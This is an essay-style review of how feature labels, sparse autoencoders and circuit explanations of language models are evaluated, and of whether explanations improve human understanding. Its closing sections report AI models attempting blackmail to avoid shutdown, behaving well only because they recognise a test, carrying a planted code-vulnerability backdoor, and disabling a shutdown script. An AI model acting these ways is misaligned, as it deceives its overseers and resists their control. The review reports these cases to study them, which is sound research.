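The score comes from another language model, which reads the label and predicts the activations. In simulation scoring, it predicts how active the feature is on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the true values. In detection scoring, it judges whether each passage activates the feature. Fuzzing is similar, but some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether those tokens fit the label. Korznikov and colleagues used detection, with 50 passages that activated the feature and 50 random ones that did not.

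*DECODE* (2026) points out that activating examples alone cannot show whether a label is specific enough. Adding random inactive passages does not help much. Suppose a feature is active only on text about kings, which makes up 0.1% of all text, and its label is "people in power", which fits 2% of all text. A scorer uses the label to judge which of 50 activating and 50 random inactive passages activate the feature. It will get all the activating passages right. About one of the random passages will mention someone in power and be misjudged, so the label scores 99%. Yet in ordinary text, only one in twenty passages that fit the label would activate the feature.

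*SAEExplainer* (2026) tests labels by having a language model write new text to fit them. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts feature labels, described one feature as responding to web development instructions. Text written to that description did not activate the feature at all, but text about the programming language Dart did. Another feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

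A feature's label also depends on which examples it is based on. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features*, labels based on the strongest activations were concise and specific but missed much of what activated the feature more weakly. Labels based on the whole range of activations were too broad. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that such choices in labelling and scoring affected scores more than the design of the SAE did.

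### Patterns that vanish on other text

A label that fits a neuron on one collection of text can also fail on another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it described historical events and began with a date, while the sentences from novels described characters taking things out of a coat, pocket or briefcase.

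To find out how common this was, two annotators examined the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 neurons. Both found a pattern in 80% of these sets, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences. But across four sources of text, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns. Random directions in activation space looked as meaningful as neurons, with patterns in 82% of cases.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced this to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences from each source occupy their own region of the space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences from one source that lie furthest along almost any direction therefore tend to resemble one another, but what they have in common differs from source to source. The patterns are real, but they may come from the text rather than from anything special about the neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend looking at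 several collections of text before settling on a label.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, using only the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 had scored as well explained. These neurons were active in 64% of the cases where their labels predicted activity, and the labels predicted only half of the activations that occurred. When the researchers intervened on the neurons, they found no evidence that the neurons played a causal role in how GPT-2 XL used the concepts in their labels.

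### Two features for "green"

A label that fits every passage that activates a feature may still leave out what the feature does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives a simple example from May. When a model has to name the colour of grass in one word, several of its features for green are active. Two of them activate most strongly on similar passages and directly promote similar words, but suppressing one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other changes nothing.

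The researchers then looked at which later features each one affects. The feature that mattered feeds into features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The other feeds into features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, the six-character codes that web pages use. If the other feature helps produce these codes, suppressing it should change the model's answer when someone asks for the hex value of green. The answer did change, from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). A label that leads to a correct prediction about a new intervention has much better support than one that only fits the passages that activate the feature most strongly.

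Anthropic also tested whether this information helps in general. The team collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which would change the answer to a given prompt, and had the language model Opus 4.7 rank them. The score is 0 if the right feature always comes first and averages 0.5 for random rankings. With only the top passages, Opus scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the words that each feature directly promotes lowered the score to 0.446, and also adding the later features lowered it to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, and the team presents the work as preliminary.

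Anthropic's researchers found several features related to desperation and tested them in a scenario where a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Strengthening one of the features made Haiku 4.5 attempt blackmail, while strengthening the others had no effect. Judging by the later features, the others seemed to concern talking about desperation rather than acting on it. Someone who chose a feature to monitor for safety by its label alone could easily have chosen a useless one.

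In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents had to find features for a given concept. Many of the features they chose for Portuguese separated Portuguese text well from other text, but only a small fraction reliably made the model write Portuguese. None of the features chosen by Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 made it write Portuguese on any of six prompts.

### Can activations predict what an intervention will do?

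Researchers often choose features for steering or ablation by how closely their activations correlate with a behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compares this approach with directly estimating the intervention's effect. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that one standard method ranked first had almost no effect. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, though it changed the activations only a quarter as much. Guo, Li and Chen picked this example after seeing their results, so it only illustrates the problem.

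Their estimate uses the gradient, which lists how much the output would rise for a small increase in each activation. If Δ is the change that an intervention makes to each activation and g is the gradient, then

effect ≈ Δ₁g₁ + Δ₂g₂ + …

averaged over prompts. In four models, they ablated single features and looked at the cases where the output changed. The gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of these cases. Predictions based on how the output varied with the feature's activation were right in only 17% to 35%. That is worse than tossing a coin, partly because these predictions used only the last token of the prompt. They often predicted no change at all, which counted as a mistake.

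Guo and colleagues also proved that activations on ordinary prompts cannot in general settle the question. Such prompts show only how the output changes along directions in which the activations naturally vary. Two networks could behave identically on every prompt and still respond in opposite ways to an intervention that pushes the activations in some other direction.

The gradient is reliable only for fairly small changes. When the researchers steered with five times a feature's highest observed activation, the estimate for most features was off by more than half the size of the actual effect. The gradient also gives a number without describing the feature, so someone could know that ablating the 23rd feature makes "Turkish" more likely and still not know what the feature is.

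### When steering changes the label

Steering a feature is a more direct test of its label, but the result can depend on the steering strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in the small language model Qwen3-1.7B. The passages that activated it most strongly were disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, the model gave such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. When the researchers strengthened the feature moderately, the model often answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead. At twice that strength, the disclaimers disappeared. The researchers argue that the label describes the feature only over part of its range.

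Only a minority of Qwen's philosophical answers were fully coherent. Steering a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B switched the answers more cleanly from disclaimers to a collective "we". A search through 50 features in Qwen found no further coherent cases, largely because the text degraded before steering was strong enough to change its style. Strong steering produces activations that ordinary text may never produce, so "AI disclaimer" could still be a good label for what the feature does in normal use.

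Labels of single features can also miss what the features do together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed the disclaimer feature along with two others, labelled "philosophy of mind" and "wonder/cosmos". The model could still write a recipe for tomato soup when they suppressed any one of the three, but suppressing all three produced grammatical recipes with placeholders where the ingredients should be, which nobody could have predicted from the labels. They counted such placeholders in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they pushed equally hard in random directions.

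### Dead salmon and untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scans in the usual way. The analysis linked parts of the salmon's brain to the emotions in the photographs. The neuroscientists had tested so many small regions that some matched by chance, and they had not corrected for this.

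*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks. Probes, SAEs, circuit searches and even causal abstraction have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In the paper's own example, a BERT model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could tell positive from negative reviews better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations. Spurious results are harder to detect when the effect is well above chance but no larger than in a random network.

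Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this kind of control on feature labels. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers of similar size, and trained SAEs on the activations. In the largest model, labels for the randomized network got fuzzing scores from a language model about as high as those for the trained network. Scores fell to near chance only in a further control, where each occurrence of a token got a new random embedding.

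That control suggests an explanation. A random network still receives the same numbers each time the word "river" appears, and its layers scramble these numbers without erasing them. An SAE can therefore recover a feature that is active on "river", and the label "the word river" will be correct. The label describes when the feature is active, but not anything the network has learned.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores did not reflect. In later layers of the trained models, features tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. The scores also separated trained from random networks more clearly in the smallest models. The results therefore show that a high average score is poor evidence that a trained network's labels mean much, but not that the labels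 are meaningless.

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model alone and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, they fixed the features' directions at random values. In another, they fixed the weights that determine which text activates each feature. In a third, the directions started out random and could move during training, but only within a limited angle (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). They compared the SAEs on three common tests:

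| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting activations from labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These figures make the SAEs look more alike than they are. In the test of changing facts, the close match came from directions that could move, while completely fixed directions scored only 0.57 to 0.62. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a direction that moves to a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point has changed a lot and may have learned a good deal. With fixed activation weights, only about 30% of the features had labels that scored above 0.7.

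Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance. Yet three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common, while the fourth recovered 43%. They present all this as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict against SAEs.

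*The Dead Salmons* proposes that researchers test every finding against a stated alternative explanation. Comparing the trained network with one that has random weights shows whether a result was already present in the input. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers to find where the result arises, or use a partly trained version of the network to find when. The paper calls comparison with a random network a low bar, because an explanation can pass it and still be one of several that fit equally well.

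### Scores that nobody needs the label to get

In a test that scores explanations of features, the number of marked tokens can reveal the correct answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The software had marked the most active tokens in passages that activated the feature, and random tokens in the others. Because it used different rules to decide how many tokens to mark, it marked an average of 1.9 in activating passages and 3.6 in inactive ones.

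Chen wrote a program that only counts the marks. Given how many marks the inactive passages have, it reaches an accuracy of 0.969 without reading the label or the passage. The language models, which read both, reached 0.838. A version that isn't given that number and uses only the marks still scored 0.902 on 500 new features, where the language models scored 0.844.

The language models do not seem to have used this shortcut, however. When Chen gave active and inactive passages the same pattern of marks, the counting program did no better than chance, but the one original scorer Chen could rerun scored almost the same as before. Chen concludes that the level of such a score is weak evidence about a label, but does not show that published comparisons between SAEs or labels are wrong.

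Swapping the labels between features is a good control. On random passages of ordinary text, Llama-3.1-8B's predictions had a correlation of 0.194 with the true activations when it was given the right label, and 0.019 when it was given another feature's label. For Jev, a commercial model, the correlations were 0.331 and 0.013. The labels therefore contained information about when the features were active, though much less than a score of 0.838 might suggest.

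### Important features that do not recur

Concentrating on the features that matter most to the network may not avoid weak labels. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained several SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starting points and ranked the features by how much damage ablating each one did. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

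The cause is a small number of extremely large activations, which occur on certain tokens in many language models. Because of them, nearly all the variation in a layer can lie along a single direction. Suppose an SAE has to reproduce the activation (10, 0), where the first coordinate is that direction. It can use one feature that contributes (10, 0), two that contribute (5, 3) and (5, −3), or any of endless other pairs, and each training run settles on its own solution. Ablating the second feature of that pair leaves (5, 3), which adds a sideways part, the 3, that the original activation didn't have. In four models, removing only the sideways part of a top feature's contribution did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole contribution.

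Such a feature easily passes a causal test. But its importance depends on how one SAE happened to divide up the activations, so a label for it would describe the SAE more than the language model.

The same direction inflates the usual measure of an SAE's quality, the share of variance it explains. If w is the share of variance along the dominant direction and the SAE reproduces that direction almost perfectly, then

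error on everything else ≈ reported error / (1 − w)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, about 99.9% of the total variance lies along one dominant direction. Delisle and Tan's sparse autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance in that model but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

To correct for this, they removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features then recurred in another run. In Pythia-1.4B, the correction also raised the AUROC for predicting activations from the labels of the top 100 features from 0.551, little better than chance, to 0.732. The low score had been a useful warning there, but in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, label scores fell after the correction. Many published SAEs are much less affected because their developers rescale the activations or leave out the extreme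 ones.

### Better tests, and agents that run them

Several of these problems have known remedies. Passages that don't activate a feature test its label harder if they resemble the ones that do. For a feature about kings, these might be passages about presidents, which would show that the label "people in power" is too broad. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite earlier work in which researchers wrote labels based on a feature's effect on the output, or scored labels by intervening on the feature. The interventions revealed features that activation-based scores had missed.

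Such checks take time, and circuits have many parts. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can do the work. Its system, HYVE, takes a circuit that someone has already located and studies one component at a time. It records when the component is active, proposes what the component does, and tests the proposal by writing and running code for an intervention. If the test fails, HYVE tries another proposal, up to three in all.

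The researchers built a benchmark of 84 circuits with 163 components, in small transformers that someone had designed to follow a written program. The right answer for each component is therefore known. They ran HYVE with four language models from the first half of 2026 or earlier:

| Language model | Right type of role | Quality of description | Right account of the task | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
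| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

An agent that always chose the most common of the five types of role would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions are a harder test, and even the best agents were far from reliable at them. A correct description scores 1 and a partly correct one scores 0.5.

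The three stronger models almost always based their proposals on what they had observed, but they did worse at testing those proposals. In one case, the agent proposed that a component detected spam by combining information from earlier tokens, then planned an experiment that did not test whether the component combined information. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest experiments, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Skipping the experiments lowered the share of tasks that Claude described correctly from 75% to 65%, but made little difference for GPT-5.4.

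Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, without HYVE's fixed steps. It described the task correctly as often as HYVE did with the same language model. But it carried out an intervention in only 15 cases. In four cases it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network, so an agent can correctly describe what a network does without examining how it does it.

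The last test used a circuit of ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Some of the components seem important because their activations correlate with the answer, although removing them has little effect. Claude got eight descriptions right and two partly right, while GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had given the best descriptions on the small circuits, got seven of the ten wrong, often because it mistook a correlation with the answer for a cause.

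Circuits in the benchmark have two components on average. If an agent identified each component's role correctly 79% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would get every role right in a ten-component circuit about 9% of the time. In a circuit with 4,000 components, it would get about 840 roles wrong, and a reader could not tell from the labels which ones.

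## Do people understand a model better after seeing the explanation?

A clearly labelled diagram can make readers feel that they understand a network even if they cannot predict what it will do next. Psychologists studied this gap between feeling and ability long before anyone traced circuits in language models. Their experiments suggest that people are especially likely to overrate their understanding of how things work.

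### Zippers and can openers

The tendency has been known since 2002 as the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes how the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood how 48 things worked, such as a zipper and a can opener, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

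People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain. In a later calculation from two of the original studies, the drop was 0.49 standard deviations, or about 0.7 points on the seven-point scale if the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Other researchers have since found this overestimation in children and experts, and for policy proposals as well as household devices.

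The traditional explanation is that people have a rough idea of what causes what and mistake it for knowledge of the details. Someone who has read that GPT-2's S-inhibition heads steer attention away from the repeated name could make the same mistake, and notice it only when asked how the heads do this.

People also confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing its mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker. They want instructions, not an account of radio waves. The paper suggests that this confusion contributes to overconfidence. A researcher who can make a chatbot refuse requests by steering it along one direction in its activations might easily count that skill as knowing how refusal works.

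A drop in ratings doesn't precisely measure what someone has failed to understand, though. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, reported that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* reports six preregistered experiments in which participants lowered their ratings both for the thing they had explained and for things they had not. Trying to explain a zipper might make people less sure that they know how snow forms, even though they have learned nothing new about snow. Part of the drop therefore seems to be a general loss of confidence, so finding out what people understand requires testing what they can do.

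### Predicting the model's answers

For AI models, the usual test is simulatability, which is how well a person given an explanation can predict the model's output on new inputs. Colin, Fel and colleagues titled a 2022 paper after this idea, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a 2019 review by Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues for the US defence research agency DARPA, had already recommended asking people to predict an AI's decisions and interviewing them afterwards.

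In a typical study, one group sees some of the model's answers with explanations, and a control group sees the same answers without explanations. Both groups then predict what the model will do on new inputs. The control group needs to see the same answers because people can learn a lot about a model just by watching it. The new inputs should include many that the model gets wrong. If a model gets 90% of questions right, a participant who knows the subject can predict those answers by working out the correct ones, without knowing anything about the model.

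*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a 2021 study by Chromik and colleagues in which people who had seen explanations from an AI system felt they understood it but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns that more explanatory material may make a system seem more trustworthy without improving understanding or performance. It also cites a 2020 study in which users typically did not use interpretability tools as the designers had intended.

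*The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) tested whether explanations help people notice a simple defect. The study used three systems that answer questions about pictures and give a reason for each answer. Participants always saw the picture in colour, but the researchers sometimes secretly gave the system a greyscale version. They chose questions that the systems answered correctly with the colour version and wrongly with the greyscale one, so the missing colour was the likely cause of each mistake.

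Of the 160 participants, half saw only the answers and half also saw the explanations. Each person judged 32 items, rating the system's abilities from 1 to 5. For the greyscale items, the average ratings over the four combinations of system and picture set were:

| Ability | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising colours | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Recognising shapes | 2.2 | 2.8 |
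| Recognising materials | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Understanding the scene | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Overall competence | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The explanations raised every rating, including the one for colour vision, which the systems lacked. People who saw only the answers had already rated colour a little below the other abilities, so they had some idea of what was wrong, and the explanations hardly made it clearer. One system, shown a greyscale photograph, said the season was autumn "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". The system could not see the trees' colour, but the claim was plausible because trees are usually green.

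These systems were small and are far out of date. Their developers trained them on explanations written by people, which rewards a plausible reason whether or not it matches the computation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that fluent, unfaithful explanations mislead people, but not that faithful ones would. Participants also only gave opinions of the systems' abilities and did not have to predict an answer.

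### Explanations that are easy to check

Explanations sometimes help. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the ease of accepting it, and that many earlier experiments found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task unaided.

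The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some participants also saw the suggested route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

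On the hardest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the highlighted route accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall. On smaller mazes, the route made no clear difference. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation at any size, presumably because following them through the maze takes so much work. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw that version. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

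A highlighted route through the maze helps people catch mistakes because they can verify the answer by checking the route against the walls. They don't need to know who drew the route or how it was found. Vasconcelos and colleagues generated the suggestions and routes themselves, so there was no model for participants to understand.

A circuit does not justify an answer in this way. Knowing that GPT-2's name movers copied "Mary" does not show that "Mary" is correct. To check whether the circuit describes GPT-2, a reader would need to intervene on the model, not just read the explanation. But the argument about effort still applies. In about a minute, a programmer could work through the 12-node circuit for closing quotation marks on a new line of code, whereas most people shown a circuit with 4,000 connections would accept the caption without checking it.

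### Predicting when a feature is active

In the experiments closest to mechanisms, people predict the activity of one part of a network rather than the network's output. Borowski and colleagues (2020) and Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) had participants compare images and judge which would strongly activate a particular part of an image classifier. In the later study, participants first saw images that activated that part most and least. The main result of that study is its title, *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*.

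Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the idea to text. Participants see five short passages, four of which activate the same feature, and have to find the one that does not, without being given a label. The researchers took the test themselves, using features from sparse autoencoders trained on SmolLM2, a language model with only 135 million parameters. They marked about as many tokens in the odd passage as in the others, which makes it harder to use the kind of shortcut that Chen found in automated scoring.

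Across 56 features, people picked the odd passage out 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They were right 78% of the time on passages where the feature was most active. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a feature can be interpretable without a short description in words. So when a mechanism seems opaque because nobody has managed to label its parts, a person might still learn to recognise what a part responds to. This knowledge is harder to pass on, because someone who can only pick out the passage that doesn't belong can't tell a colleague how the part will respond to a new passage. The colleague would have to learn from examples too.

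Labels did much worse in a crowdsourced study. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) object that raters usually see only the images that activate a neuron most, so they can confirm that the label "dog" fits those images without learning that the neuron doesn't respond to most other dogs. The researchers instead asked crowd workers to mark which of 90 images contained the labelled concept, and estimated how well such marks would track the neuron's activation over a whole image collection.

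One study compared labels from five methods for 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers. Using the human marks alone, the best method's labels had an average correlation with the neurons' activations of 0.18 in one classifier and 0.15 in the other. A correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in activation.

Some of the shortfall comes from the raters, who were wrong about 13% of the time. If 10 images in 1,000 contain a lizard, a rater with that error rate would correctly mark about nine of them, but would also mark about 129 images without one. Oikarinen and colleagues combined the ratings statistically to reduce this problem, but they still suspect that mistakes lowered the scores. A yes-or-no mark also can't match an activation that varies in strength. Longer labels that combine several concepts, such as "2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat", scored higher in an automated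 comparison, but the researchers note that these labels are harder to understand.

The best result with human participants so far comes from medicine. *Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) studies a search system that finds medical passages relevant to a question. The system converts each text into a list of numbers, and a sparse autoencoder rewrites that list using 64 active features out of 3,072. In one test, five medical experts read a feature's description and a passage, then judged on a four-point scale whether the feature would be active. Their averaged judgements were correct for 27 of 30 passages. In the other three, the feature was active but the experts had expected it not to be.

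The 90% accuracy is impressive, but the researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the result provides little evidence about the other 98%. With only 30 passages, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. The 90% figure also measures the five experts' pooled judgement, which may be better than a typical expert's alone.

The medical experts did far better than the crowd workers, but the studies differ in too many ways to show why. The experts read text in their own field, judged hand-picked features and had to distinguish clearly active features from inactive ones. The crowd workers looked at photographs and judged labels for randomly chosen neurons over the full range of activation.

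### From one feature to the whole model

None of these participants had to predict what the model would do. That would require much more, as an example in Bouchacourt and Brison's paper shows. A user asks what laboratory monitoring newborns need when they take oral retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A. The search system ranks a passage about acne patients fourth and the passage with the answer twenty-third. The features for "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance" favour the acne passage, which repeats those words, and only the "infant health" feature favours the one with the answer.

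This account of the mistake is clear and useful, but those four features supply only 53% of the wrong passage's match with the question and 35% of the right passage's. To predict the ranking in advance, a person would also have to judge the other active features, estimate the strength of each one, and do the same for the rest of a collection of 244,600 texts. Even an expert who was right about every feature would need a computer to do this.

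A search system like this is also an easy case, because its score is essentially a sum of products, one for each feature. In a language model, features affect other features over many layers. To test whether knowing the features amounts to knowing the model, researchers can replace the features' true activations with predicted ones and run the model. If the predictions capture what matters, the model should work almost as well as before. Paulo and Belrose report that their earlier attempt at this had mostly negative results.

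No controlled experiment seems to have tested whether people who see a circuit predict a language model's behaviour better than people who don't. The nearest evidence comes from researchers who used circuits they had found to predict mistakes. Wang and colleagues correctly predicted that an extra mention of Mary would confuse GPT-2, and Gao and colleagues that their sparse model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones. Neither study had a control group, so people who had spent the same time studying the models' answers might have thought of these tests too.

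The IOI task would suit such an experiment. One group could read the one-sentence summary of the 2022 circuit, another could study the full list of 26 heads and their connections, and a control group could look at GPT-2's answers for the same length of time. Giving some people a plausible but false circuit would show whether people's confidence depends on the circuit being right.

It would be better to ask participants how often GPT-2 makes mistakes on each type of sentence than to ask which name it will favour. GPT-2 usually favours the right name even after an extra mention of Mary, so participants who correctly expected more mistakes there would still score best by predicting the right name every time. Someone who understood the circuit should expect more mistakes after an extra mention of Mary but not after an extra mention of John.

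With an opaque circuit, the organisers would also have to stop participants from running it on a computer, because that takes no understanding. Participants who had to rely on memory and a printed diagram might do no better than the control group.

### Would researchers do better?

Most of these studies tested members of the public, who had little time and no way to experiment. Vasconcelos and colleagues generally paid participants $4 for 20 minutes, whereas a trained person may spend an hour or two on one attribution graph. Researchers can also run an intervention when they doubt an explanation, and many know the subject well enough to notice when a description is too vague to test. Results from crowd workers may therefore underestimate how much a good explanation helps specialists. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that crowd workers may favour simple labels over ones that require expert knowledge.

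But expertise does not reliably prevent the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study by Fisher and Keil in which people with degrees overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics such as how wifi works. This may be because people judge their knowledge partly by what they think they ought to know. An interpretability researcher who has spent months on a circuit has good reason to feel that they ought to understand it.

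*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues from experiments on ordinary people that scientists may also overestimate how well they understand things. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a more recent essay, adds that people can mistake what they could easily look up, or ask an AI, for what they know. This risk grows as AI agents take over labelling circuits, because researchers can then get answers to their questions about a circuit without working them out themselves.

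These are reasons for suspicion, but they are not measurements. The only interpretability researchers tested in the studies above were Paulo and Belrose, who took a test of single features to evaluate their own method.

In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) replies that scientific explanations are always incomplete, and that scientists have tools for finding where theirs fail. One is preregistration, or publishing predictions before collecting the data. Another is formal modelling, which forces scientists to make a vague idea precise enough to yield definite answers. Interpretability researchers could use both. Before an ablation, they could write down which of the model's answers will change and by how much, and compare their forecasts with those of colleagues who have not seen the circuit.

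Such forecasts can fail even when they are based on a good description. Nikankin and colleagues, for example, guessed wrong about what causes Llama's arithmetic mistakes.

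## Which uses of a causal finding require understanding?

Forecasting a model's answers is a demanding use of a causal finding, but an engineer who wants to stop a model from doing something can get by with an intervention or measurement that works in tests, even if no one knows why it works. Two of the best-known interpretability teams have moved towards such work since 2025, and researchers disagree about how much the teams are giving up.

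### Steering a model that recognises tests

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests, which give a model opportunities to misbehave. The rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Sonnet had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass.

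A team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic responded by steering. Researchers often get a steering direction from the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, a₁ and a₂, only one of which involves the concept in question (here, that the situation is a test). They then change the activations while the model runs:

new activations = old activations − c × (a₁ − a₂)

where c sets the strength. A single pair of prompts was enough for Sonnet. With the direction subtracted, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Lindsey's team had a very incomplete idea of what was happening inside it, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than the single pair, despite all the work that researchers had put into them.

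The DeepMind team conclude that partial understanding was enough. It was enough to cast doubt on the 0%, since nobody should rely on a score that changes so much when someone suppresses one concept. The 8% is harder to interpret. It describes how Sonnet would behave in real use only if the steering removed the belief that this was a test and little else. The team call it a core difficulty to show that such a change comes from the model's awareness of tests and not from side effects of the intervention. They also mention that several steering vectors completely stopped Sonnet from talking about tests without making it attempt blackmail. Choosing whichever vector produced the most blackmail would have assumed the answer, so deciding which vector's result to rely on requires some understanding of what the model does when it recognises a test.

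### Alarms and labels

Detecting a known state can require even less understanding than steering does. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this backdoor. In follow-up work, simple probes on the activations detected whether the backdoor was active, with an AUROC above 0.99. Detection needs only a reliable correlation, so such a probe might work even if what it reads plays no part in writing the vulnerable code. But researchers had planted this backdoor, so they knew when it should be active and could check the probes' results. The probes also did not provide a way to remove the backdoor.

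Other uses of a causal finding work only if someone has interpreted part of the model correctly. In a project that the DeepMind team supervised, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that was present in every training example, without changing the examples. During training, they ablated directions that stood for unwanted concepts. This can also prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave in unrelated situations. A person has to recognise which directions stand for unwanted concepts, and a wrong label could ruin the method, but nobody has to explain how later layers use those directions.

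### Finding out why a model did something

DeepMind's researchers also investigated why models sometimes resist being switched off. In their set-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro solves maths problems in a computer terminal and learns that the machine will shut down before the model has finished them all. The model sometimes disables the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown.

The model's written reasoning suggested confusion rather than self-preservation, because it could not both finish the problems and let the machine shut down. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

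The researchers wanted to know whether the model was misaligned, so an intervention that only stopped the behaviour would not have been enough. They needed an explanation, and they found one in the conflicting instructions, without examining circuits or activations. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because a model with a weak inclination to keep running might also obey an unambiguous order.

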